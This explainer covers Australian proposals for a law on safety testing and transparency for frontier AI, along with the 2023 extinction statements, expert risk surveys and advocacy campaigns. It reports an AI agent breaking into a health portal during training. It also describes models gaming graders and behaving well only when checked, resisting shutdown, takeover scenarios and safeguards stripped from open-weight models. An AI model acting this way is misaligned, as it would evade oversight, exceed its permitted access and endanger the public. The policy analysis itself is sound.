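# Calls for an Australian law on safety testing and transparency for frontier AI models

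## Frontier AI models and what a safety testing and transparency law would require

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make such models, and nearly all of these companies are based outside Australia. Since 2023, Australian researchers and campaigners have asked the federal Parliament to make these companies test their models for serious dangers and disclose the results. In 2024 the government proposed a broader set of mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, but it dropped them in December 2025. On 10 November 2026 it announced six duties for frontier AI companies, which it plans to legislate in 2027.

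The term "general-purpose" in that definition distinguishes these models from older AI systems, which mostly did one job, such as reading X-rays or flagging suspicious card payments. A regulator of medicine or banking could judge those systems by that job. A general-purpose model writes, programs and translates, and as an "agent" it can operate other software through many steps with little supervision. Businesses also build it into products its maker doesn't know about. The Australian Government (2026), replying to a Senate inquiry, put AI in the same class of technology as electricity.

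A model's developer is the company that trains it, and its deployer is the business or agency that uses it in a product or service. If a bank's customer-service chatbot runs on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is the developer and the bank is the deployer. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

### Which models count

A law on frontier models has to say which models it covers, and legislators can define them either by the computing power used to train them or by what they can do.

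Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, using a huge body of text and other data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and attaches extra duties to it, once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. By that estimate, a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold, while a model with 100 billion parameters trained on the same text would need about 9 × 10²⁴, just below it.

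A compute threshold is convenient because the developer chooses both numbers before training starts, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply. But compute is only a proxy for danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually stops matching the models that legislators meant to cover.

A law could instead define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities. The Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI industry in Australia*, a chapter from a 2024 Senate committee report, defines them as general-purpose systems whose capabilities could severely threaten public safety and global security. Its examples include designing chemical weapons, exploiting flaws in safety-critical software and evading human control. This definition addresses the dangers directly, but nobody knows whether a model has these capabilities until someone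 tests it, so a developer that never tests can say in good faith that the law does not apply to it. A law can avoid this problem by using compute to decide who must test, and the test results to decide what else they must do.

Australian officials have so far used looser wording. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, which advises government agencies on security, describes frontier AI as the most advanced models available. The November announcement similarly defines frontier AI companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms* (2026). A bill will need a firmer definition, because this wording ranks models against one another. Taken literally, it would exempt a model from the law as soon as better ones arrived, even though its capabilities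 had not changed.

### One model from training to release

A frontier model can cause harm during training, when it exists only on the company's servers and the public doesn't know about it, because developers let models practise tasks as agents, with software tools and sometimes a connection to the internet. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal linked to Australia's public health system. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had added monitoring so that staff could stop training if a model went onto the internet in a way it should not. A law could require containment at this stage, meaning barriers between the model and outside systems, and someone to watch those barriers.

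Next, the company's engineers use the model internally, before customers get it, to write code or run experiments. A duty to test before internal use would make the company check the model for dangerous abilities, compare the results with limits it had already written down, and restrict staff access until it knew whether the model was within them. A law that applies only to release would not cover this stage. Britain has no frontier AI statute either. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reviews the whole sequence and lists ten gaps, including weak controls on training, containment and use inside the company.

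Before it sells access to the model, the company will probably run a larger set of tests. Specialists try to get the model to help with a chemical weapon or an attack on a computer network, and look for ways around its refusals. Many developers already do some of this. A duty to test before release would require all of them to do it and to keep records that a regulator could demand. But if the law sets no risk threshold, a company can run every test, get an alarming result, and decide for itself that the result is tolerable. The first gap the British committee identifies is the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds, and its members think a government accountable to Parliament must make those decisions.

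Independent evaluation would leave some of that judgement to people outside the company. The developer would have to give an outside body access to the model and enough time to test it, preferably without the usual safeguards, because a model's refusals reveal little about what it can do. At present, companies grant this access voluntarily. Australia's AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, tests new models and works with frontier companies under memorandums of understanding. Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland welcomed its creation but noted that its staff would have to "negotiate with AI companies for access and transparency", in remarks published by the Australian Computer Society (ACS). Britain's older institute also relies on voluntary cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calls its work invaluable, but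 warns that such cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when the company and the public testers disagree about a model's safety.

A law could also require the company to publish a safety and security framework, a written account of which dangers it tests for, what results would concern it, and what it would then do. Outsiders can hold the company to this framework only if it is specific, and a framework full of phrases like "appropriate measures" commits the company to very little. The value of this duty therefore depends on how much detail the law requires and on whether a company breaks the law by departing from its own framework.

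The company then releases the model. It can keep the parameters on its own servers and let customers use the model over the internet, so that it can still watch for misuse, repair faults or withdraw the model. Or it can publish the parameters for anyone to download. Nobody can recall an open-weight model like this, and the British committee asks for stronger safeguards before any such irreversible step. If a regulator had the power to order a company to delay, restrict or withdraw a model, it could use that power at any time for a model on the company's servers, but an order would be useless once the company had published the parameters.

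The last duty, incident reporting, applies at every stage from training onwards. The company would have to keep logs, decide whether each event meets a legal definition of a serious incident, and report those that do to the regulator within a set time. OpenAI did not disclose the June breach until September, and Kwon told the Australian inquiry that it would support a mandatory reporting framework for similar incidents. This is probably the least contentious duty, but it is also the only one that has no effect until something has gone wrong.

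### Promises, disclosure, tests and licences

In public debate, "regulation" tends to cover all of these kinds of rule. They are easiest to tell apart by what a company must do when a test finds a problem.

Under a voluntary commitment, a company is expected to do what it has promised but faces no legal penalty if it does not. Australia relied on voluntary instruments for years. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026) lists the AI Ethics Principles of 2019, the Voluntary AI Safety Standard of 2024 and the Guidance for AI Adoption of October 2025. The 2024 Senate inquiry gives some idea of how much companies disclose voluntarily. It cited a Stanford University index that scores models on 100 transparency indicators. In the May 2024 edition, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 49, Google's Gemini 47 and Amazon's Titan 41. Senators also asked Amazon, Meta and Google how they used personal data from their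 other services to train AI, and the committee called their answers largely opaque. These figures are old, and the worst gaps concerned training data, so they are evidence about openness in general and only indirectly about safety tests.

A transparency duty would require a company to report a bad test result to the public or a regulator, but the company could still release the model. The pressure on the company would come from how customers, journalists, investors and governments respond to the information. A company that has run no tests may have nothing to report, so campaigners usually ask for testing duties as well. A testing duty would make the company look for dangers, to a standard set by someone else, but would not by itself forbid release.

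Under a licensing scheme, a company may not train or release a model until an authority approves it, so the developer must show that the model is safe enough. A power to stop a release is milder, because release remains lawful unless the regulator steps in, and the regulator must show grounds for doing so.

The duties the Australian government announced in November combine disclosure with testing. They include risk assessments, third-party evaluation of models, incident reports and continuing disclosure of safety frameworks, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence proposed something closer to licensing. In an October letter to the prime minister, it recommended that companies be allowed to train new models in Australia only if security agencies get early access to them.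 Its final report again backs conditions on companies that train advanced models in the country, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. Such conditions would not apply to companies that train their models elsewhere.

### Regulating models or regulating uses

Behind the choice of duty lies an older disagreement about what the law should attach to, and the Australian positions divide on it.

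A rule on uses governs what someone does with AI. If an employer uses a model to rank job applicants and the ranking discriminates against women, the rule applies to the employer, whichever model it used. People who favour this approach argue that the same model can be harmless in a recipe app and dangerous in a hospital, and that regulators of medicine, employment or credit already know their fields. The European ban on social scoring is a rule of this kind, and so is a change to Australia's privacy rules that takes effect on 10 December 2026. Neely (2026) explains in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* that organisations under the Privacy Act must then say in their privacy policies when they have arranged for a computer program to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people.

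A rule on models binds the developer, however the model is later used. The argument for it is that rules on deployers would miss some dangers. A criminal who wants help with a weapon will not comply with such rules, and an agent that escapes during training has not yet reached any customer. Fixing a fault once, at the developer, may also be more efficient than fixing it in each of the thousands of products that inherit it. Governments regulate power stations as well as appliances, so comparing AI to electricity does not settle whether to regulate models or only their uses.

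Most Australian policy before 2026 focused on how AI is used. The Senate committee of 2024 called mainly for dedicated legislation on "high-risk uses" of AI, with a list of examples, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*. The guardrails that the government later dropped would have bound both providers and deployers of AI, but only in high-impact settings, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. The National AI Plan of December 2025 returned to relying on existing law. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the plan has the AI Safety Institute advise existing regulators, who make sure that AI companies comply. A list of priorities from the Attorney-General's Department covers privacy, workplaces, consumer law and a "digital duty of care". The six duties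 of November 2026 depart from this approach because they apply to a few developers based on the models they make.

The two approaches can coexist, and Britain may adopt both. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a British parliamentary human rights committee wants due diligence duties on developers as well as deployers. In Australia, the dispute is largely about which approach should come first and whether the second is worth its cost.

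### The position in December 2026

Australia has no frontier AI statute. On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory national standards for AI and set up an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet to design and legislate them. A consultation paper followed in September and the six duties in November. White & Case and Neely both expect legislation early in 2027, though EconoTimes noted on the day of the November announcement that the government had set no date for introducing it. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported on 24 November that the joint select committee's final report makes more than 40 recommendations, including a new parliamentary committee to monitor AI, and that none of them is law. A separate bill on a digital duty of care, the subject of the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation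 Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), amends online safety law and is not a scheme for testing frontier models. Some websites have reported the six duties as settled law. The headline on Mills (2026), *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, says that Australia "legislates" them, although the article says legislation is expected in early 2027.

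## The 2023 extinction warnings and the evidence behind them

Australians who want a testing law for frontier models often start from two short texts that American non-profits published in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. The letter contains a long list of policies but very little about extinction. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a single sentence, which is only about the risk of extinction and contains no policies.

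### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, publicly and verifiably. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. Companies and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and which should ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute did not want to halt all AI research or stop people using products already on the market.

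The signatories asked whether machines should flood people's information channels with propaganda and take over all the jobs, and then whether humanity should risk building minds that might replace it. The letter does not use the word "extinction". The signatories wanted governments to set up regulators dedicated to AI, track highly capable systems and large stocks of computing power, require watermarks on machine-made content, establish auditing and certification, impose liability for harm, and fund safety research. The Australian government's plan of November 2026 also includes a dedicated regulator and outside evaluation. It does not include the pause the signatories had called for, which no major laboratory observed in 2023.

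More than 1,100 people signed within about a week, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and the count later reached 31,810. InnovationAus' *Aussie academics join push to pause AI training beyond GPT-4* named sixteen signatories at Australian universities and government agencies, including Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, Seth Lazar of the Australian National University (ANU), and Richard Dazeley, a professor of AI at Deakin University. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, also named Robert Brooks of the University of New South Wales (UNSW) and Joachim Diederich of the University of Queensland. Several of the sixteen worked in unrelated fields such as molecular evolution and materials science, so the list is weak evidence of what Australian AI researchers as a group believed. Few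 signatures came from the companies that would have had to pause. Information Age counted three people at Google, three at its subsidiary DeepMind and one at Meta.

### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. Its signatories said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The centre kept the text short to make severe risks easier to raise and to show experts how many of their colleagues shared the concern.

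This time the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that Meta's leaders did not sign. The signatories at Australian institutions include Peter Christen and Terrence Mernagh of ANU, who had also signed the pause letter, Simon Goldstein of the Australian Catholic University, Manuel Graeber of the University of Sydney, Mary-Anne Williams of UNSW and Bill Simpson-Young, chief executive of the Gradient Institute, which studies responsible AI. Three Australian-born philosophers at overseas universities, Peter Singer, David Chalmers and Toby Ord, also signed.

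The statement contained no specific requests to governments. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, spoke of setting up guardrails and institutions, and wanted as much effort as countries have put into avoiding nuclear war. A signatory could campaign for a treaty, research funding or a complete ban, or oppose a national testing law, without contradicting the statement.

A campaigner who uses the sentence to argue for such a law has to add several claims, and the 2023 signatures are not evidence for any of them. The danger must come from a small number of identifiable models, so that the law can specify what it covers. Tests must reveal the danger while someone can still act. Companies must be unlikely to run good enough tests, or to act on bad results, unless a government makes them. An Australian statute must also either reach developers overseas or add something to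 what other governments already require.

Some of the signatories soon argued that regulation should be compulsory. In May 2024 a group of leading researchers published a paper on managing extreme AI risks. Stuart Russell, a co-author, said it called for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry" (University of Oxford, 2024). In Australia, a July 2023 letter had already made requests to the federal government based on the warning.

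### How AI could lead to extinction

The argument behind the statement has four steps, and each depends on the one before.

First, developers build AI systems that do better than people at most of the tasks that give people power, such as planning, programming, persuading and making weapons. Some versions of the argument add a feedback loop, in which AI takes over AI research and each generation of systems designs the next one faster.

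Second, some of these systems end up with goals that their developers did not intend. Developers train a model to score well on something they can measure, such as the approval of human graders, because they cannot write "be helpful and honest" directly into its billions of parameters. The model can then learn to please the graders without learning to be right. People notice and correct this while the model is weak, but a more capable model could behave well whenever it expects to be checked. Its test results would then look the same as those of a model with the intended goals.

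Third, people lose control. Whatever its goal, a system will usually achieve more if nobody switches it off and it has money, computing power and access to other systems. AI safety researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. It means that a system can resist correction without being hostile to people or wanting to live. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described how this step would end in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. According to the text published in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), in an AI takeover, AI systems would be making the decisions that matter on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military.

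The fourth claim is that everyone would die. A takeover would not guarantee this, and Christiano treats the two separately. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if humans could not keep the environment habitable.

The probabilities of the four steps are multiplied together, so modest disagreements about each step produce large disagreements about the result. A 50% chance for each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gives about 6%. A 70% chance for each gives 24%, and a 30% chance gives less than 1%.

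Misuse is a separate route and does not require an AI to have an unintended goal. A government, a criminal group or a single person could direct an obedient model to design a pathogen or attack essential computer systems. The 2024 paper also described AI systems deploying biological and other weapons in open conflict. Misuse is more plausible than a takeover because people with such intentions already exist. It is harder to see how misuse would kill everyone, so it supports a warning about mass death better than one about extinction.

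### What AI researchers believe

The largest survey on the question, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), came out in January 2024. A team led by the research group AI Impacts emailed people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues. It received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on AI risk, the team described the survey only vaguely in the invitation and offered every participant a payment.

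They put the extinction question in three ways, and each respondent saw at most one of them.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Humans' inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

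The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance at 10% or more. All three questions cover disempowerment as well as extinction, so it is slightly inaccurate to describe even the lowest figure as "a 5% chance of extinction".

The answers in the table also depended heavily on wording. The median doubled when the question named loss of control of AI as the cause, as it also did in the 2022 survey. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability cannot be higher than the one in the first row. Adding a limit of 100 years, which can only reduce the probability, left the median unchanged. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but when they were asked about every occupation, the date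 they gave was 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they had first seen the odds of other rare events.

Respondents were more divided on the individual steps of the argument than the headline suggests. Grace and colleagues gave some of them a summary of Russell's case that an advanced system will follow its instructions literally, even where the people who gave them meant something else. Of this group, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. More than 80% thought that some leading AI systems in 2043 would probably find unexpected ways to achieve goals. But taking action to gain power, which is central to the loss of control, was the only one of eleven possible traits of such systems that the median respondent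 rated as less likely than not.

These figures are good evidence of what AI researchers think. People who publish in the field do not, as a group, regard the possibility of disaster as absurd, but they have not concluded that it is likely either, since 68% thought good outcomes from machines that outperform humans were more likely than bad ones. The figures are much weaker evidence of the risk itself. An insurer can calculate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, but no such records exist for superhuman AI. A minister should therefore not treat 5% as a measured risk, or treat the uncertainty as a reason to assume the risk is zero.

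The percentage alone does not make a case for legislation, because that depends on how much a law would reduce the risk, which the survey did not cover. About 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but respondents were divided on the pace of AI progress, with 35% preferring it slower and 38% faster.

### Later surveys

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, and its *FAQ* on the method listed the results as "coming soon". Surveys published by others since then are smaller or cover different questions.

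Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning. Their opinions fell into two clusters, one that saw future AI as a tool people could always switch off and one that saw it as an agent that would develop drives of its own. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The least worried respondents knew the least about safety research, and Field concluded that better explanation might change their minds. The pattern could also arise because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. His sample was small. About 10% of the people he emailed responded, and only around ten respondents were safety researchers, most of whom he had recruited through a fellowship on AI safety.

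Survey results can depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. At a public event at Harvard University, the organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the first AI Impacts question, and the median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who choose to attend an event on existential risk are unlikely to be a representative sample. The bias can also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists the over-representation of researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential among the known problems of expert surveys.

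The most relevant recent study for Australia is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), whose corresponding author, Michael Noetel, is at the University of Queensland. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave their reasons anonymously, read one another's, and could then revise their ratings. For each of 18 risks, the experts estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities. With practical safeguards, the number of risks rated at 10% or more fell to five.

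"Catastrophe" in that study can mean more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or grave damage to things like democracy, so a very expensive cyberattack would count. These percentages are not comparable with estimates of extinction, and campaigners who quote them should also quote the definition. Saeri and colleagues mention a better comparison, a tournament in which forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Unlike the AI Impacts survey, their study also covers who should act. The experts gave the greatest responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

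### Objections and replies

Critics of the extinction argument often say that nobody has shown how it would happen. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) applies this objection to the feedback loop in which AI improves itself. He accepts that existing systems can improve parts of their own machinery, but says they do so under human direction and towards objectives supplied by humans. He compares the problem to synthesising life, where chemists can make many of a cell's components but, after seventy years, still cannot make them sustain one another. He also asks what measurable objective could have led an optimiser to calculus or general relativity.

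Klainerman's challenge is a fair answer to anyone who treats runaway self-improvement as certain, but it is weaker against the rest of the argument. A takeover would require systems that are better than people at hacking, planning and persuasion, and they could reach that level with humans still directing the research. Misuse requires even less capability. It is also odd to demand a demonstrated mechanism while opposing testing, since tests are one of the few ways to find out whether models have these abilities.

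An older version of the objection relied on a dismissive description of how AI models work, which has proved a poor guide to what they can do. When the 2023 statement appeared, Matt Duckham of RMIT University in Melbourne called the comparison with war and pandemics absurd because the technology was "just statistical models of word frequencies". RMIT University's *Claiming AI can lead to human extinction is an overreaction* quotes him as expecting the signatories to look back on it sheepishly. In September 2026, OpenAI used up to 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, though that does not make extinction likely.

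Other critics question the signatories' motives. The chief executives who signed in 2023 sell the technology, and a product that might end humanity sounds powerful. Klainerman finds it paradoxical that some of the most aggressive developers signed, and he suspects that people in the industry enjoy the doomsday scenario. This is a good reason to discount what executives say about their own models, but it explains less well why university researchers signed, or why thousands of people gave the answers they did in an anonymous survey. The suspicion may even support a testing law, because an independent evaluator would be well placed to find out whether companies exaggerate what their models can do.

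Critics also complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports their view that speculative scenarios crowd out research and regulation on discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Four experts whose research the pause letter cited voiced concern about it within about ten days, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Hendrycks said in the 2023 press release that the world had to deal with both kinds of risk, and AI researchers seem to agree. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% thought the same of worsening inequality. But Australians who want a law aimed at present harms point out that it is easier to worry about both kinds of risk than to get bills on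 both through parliament.

Finally, experts have a poor record of forecasting, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge about their own respondents. In late 2023, respondents expected it to take 27 years before there was an even chance that AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem like Navier–Stokes, but it took less than three. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved thirteen years earlier. Errors like these make the 5% estimate less trustworthy, but they do not show that it is too high. On mathematics, at least, the experts underestimated how fast AI would progress, and faster progress leaves less time to solve the problems of goals and control.

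### Warnings since 2023

Later statements have been more specific about the danger and the remedy. In 2024, Western and Chinese scientists, including Hinton and the former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin, met in Venice and declared that loss of control or malicious use of AI could be catastrophic "for all of humanity", as Futurism reported. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute went well beyond its pause letter and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 800 people signed at first, including Australian academics and activists, according to InnovationAus' *Australians Join Global Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute has since counted more than 134,000 signatures. A national testing law would be much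 milder than this prohibition, which belongs with the red lines and treaties that some campaigners now favour.

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs with the backing of some thirty governments, reviews the scientific evidence and leaves policy to governments. Saeri and colleagues describe it as a catalogue of threats ranging from biased algorithms to a catastrophic loss of control. A government can rely on the report without endorsing any campaign, but because it covers so many threats, supporters of quite different laws can cite it.

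Some recent warnings come from people who have worked at AI companies. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving AI at the risk of human extinction. CBS News reported his warning under the title *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*. His posts drew more than 170 million views within days, according to Klainerman, and researchers still at Anthropic supported him. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* argued that the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight rather than panic. Their position matters in Australia because it supports supervision of developers without requiring anyone to accept an estimate of extinction risk.

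Two months later, Christiano spoke on three consecutive nights at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. On the first night, 9 November, the day before the Australian government announced its six duties, he said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and said that AI laboratories should immediately stop some of their work on algorithms. Shivaune Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*, an article for Forbes Australia, that Hinton thinks superintelligence is closer than people expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Both men had already signed the 2023 sentence, but they now expect the danger sooner.

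Christiano's figure is one person's judgement, and it is far higher than the survey's. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century comes to about one chance in 2,000 each year, so his 10% for a single year is roughly 200 times higher. The comparison is rough, because people could survive a takeover and few researchers would spread the risk evenly. If Christiano is right, a law that Parliament passes in 2027 would take effect with much of the dangerous period already over. If the researchers of 2023 were right about the 2040s, Australia would have time to see how other countries' laws perform before settling its own.

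## The case for a binding Australian law now

Australians who want a frontier AI law soon make two arguments that don't depend on Christiano being right about the next three years. They argue that a law takes years to write, so a government that waits for clear proof of danger will start too late, and that nobody in the federal government is responsible for dangers that arise in the model itself. Much of this advocacy comes from two linked organisations. Good Ancestors is a charity that develops policies on long-term risks, and Australians for AI Safety is a campaign that publishes open letters from researchers, engineers and community organisers. Greg Sadler is chief executive of Good Ancestors and spokesperson for Australians for AI Safety. Since 2023, the two organisations have changed both what they ask for and the reasons they give.

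### From recognition to an AI Act

The campaign began in July 2023 with a letter to Ed Husic, then the minister for industry and science, who was consulting the public on how to regulate AI. In *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023), the signatories asked him to recognise the catastrophic and existential risks, address uncertain but catastrophic risks alongside known ones, work with other countries on international governance, and support research into AI safety. They did not ask for a testing law, and the closest thing to such a request was a comment from Richard Dazeley, who had also signed the pause letter. In the campaign's press release, Australians for AI Safety's *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, he said that regulation should require transparency, and that it was neither safe nor ethical to release increasingly advanced AI before people had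 tools to analyse and monitor it.

In the same press release, Sadler accused Husic of ignoring the possibility of catastrophic or existential harm and dismissing it as "darkly negative". Dynamic Business' *Aussie AI safety leaders rally for greater regulation and research* repeated the accusation. The press release quotes only those two words from Husic, so it is hard to tell whether he was rejecting the risk or complaining about the tone of the debate. Sadler replied that the signatories were not alarmists and only wanted AI safety to be "part of the mix".

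Husic's later decisions are better evidence of his views. While he was minister, Australia joined the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, whose participants promised to create or expand AI safety institutes, and in September 2024 the government proposed its mandatory guardrails. By August 2025 he had left the ministry and was arguing for a comprehensive framework, while his successor, Tim Ayres, preferred lighter regulation. Husic and the campaigners who had criticised him by then both supported legislation, regardless of his views on extinction.

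In 2024 the campaigners focused on getting Australia to keep its Seoul promise. More than 40 experts made a joint submission to the Senate inquiry into AI. Soroush Pour, whose company Harmony Intelligence tests frontier models, told senators that the next generation of models could pose grave risks to public safety. Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute* also quotes Microsoft executive Lee Hickin supporting an institute. Microsoft had little to lose by supporting one, because a research institute does not force companies to do anything.

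The demand for a binding law became prominent in March 2025, before the federal election, when a new open letter called for an AI Safety Institute and an Australian AI Act with mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. The campaigners also published a scorecard of the major parties' positions on both proposals, which they promoted in Journal of Cyber Policy's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence*. The letter compared AI with aviation, which is a good example of strict safety rules helping an industry to grow. But aviation regulators certify each type of aircraft before it carries passengers, which is closer to licensing than to testing and disclosure. They can also learn from decades of crash investigations, while nobody has such records for frontier models.

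Sadler's group wrote to the new ministers, Ayres and Andrew Charlton, on 14 May 2025, soon after the election. It made the same two requests, this time presenting them mainly as a way to "solve the trust issue" and speed up AI adoption, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts*. Kate Chaney, an independent member of the House of Representatives, has also argued that the government has too little AI expertise to respond quickly, and pointed to other countries' safety institutes.

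### How the reasons changed

In a submission to a New South Wales inquiry, Good Ancestors Policy (2023) described itself as "dedicated to reducing existential risk". By August 2025, the charity's description of itself had dropped the phrase "existential risk" and mentioned improving the long-term future of humanity and giving practical policy advice. This later description opens *Horizon 2* (2025), Good Ancestors' submission to the Department of Home Affairs on cyber security. *Horizon 2* mentions "existential cybersecurity risks" from loss of control but does not mention extinction.

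Two other arguments had taken its place, one economic and the other about national security. Good Ancestors' *Australian AI Policy White Paper* promised a "2.6x opportunity from higher trust". In *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?*, Sadler based the case for an institute on the danger that malicious people would use AI models and that developers would lose control of them, and suggested putting "security" in the institute's name, as Britain had done.

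The change was partly one of emphasis, since the 2023 letter had already made an economic argument. Good Ancestors' *Safe and responsible AI* reports that the letter to Husic said Australia would only realise the economic potential of advanced AI by making it ethical. The change was also partly tactical, as the organisers told supporters in March 2025 that they had tailored their requests to what was achievable in Australian politics. Campaigners can legitimately choose arguments that ministers will listen to, but each argument needs its own evidence. Someone can accept that AI could help criminals attack a power grid without accepting that it could kill everyone, and the two beliefs justify different amounts of regulation.

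Some campaigners still warn of extinction. Hunter Jay, an AI developer who co-founded a fruit-picking robotics company, told senators that AI "could kill literally everybody on earth" before they seek re-election in 2031. In *Dear Senators, AI is an existential risk*, he adds that current systems pose no existential risk and that governments should regulate them as tools. A later letter, *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, says that AI cyberattacks have already begun, biological risks may be months away, and loss of control is perhaps two to five years away. It says governments have failed by leaving public security dependent on the voluntary caution of companies like Anthropic.

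### Who can manage the risk

The campaigners' strongest argument, which does not depend on any forecast, is that no Australian regulator is responsible for dangers that exist before a general-purpose AI model is used in a particular industry. Australia already has regulators for medical devices and aviation, and Sadler agrees that they should deal with AI in their own fields. But if a general-purpose model can help a novice build a weapon, that danger exists before any hospital or airline buys the model. The local businesses that use the model cannot fix the problem. In Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), Sadler compares making them responsible to telling drivers to install their own airbags.

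Open-weight models are the clearest example. *Horizon 2* cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards from such models, raising their compliance with dangerous requests from less than about 5% to about 95%. An Australian agency could punish someone who used an altered model for a crime, if it could find them, but only the developer could have decided not to publish the weights.

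The argument is weaker where the harm depends on how people use a model. A business that lets an unreliable AI agent manage its security without checking the agent's work has made its own mistake, and a rule for deployers could address that. The campaigners partly accept this, since they say existing regulators could handle some of the risks with enough money and coordination.

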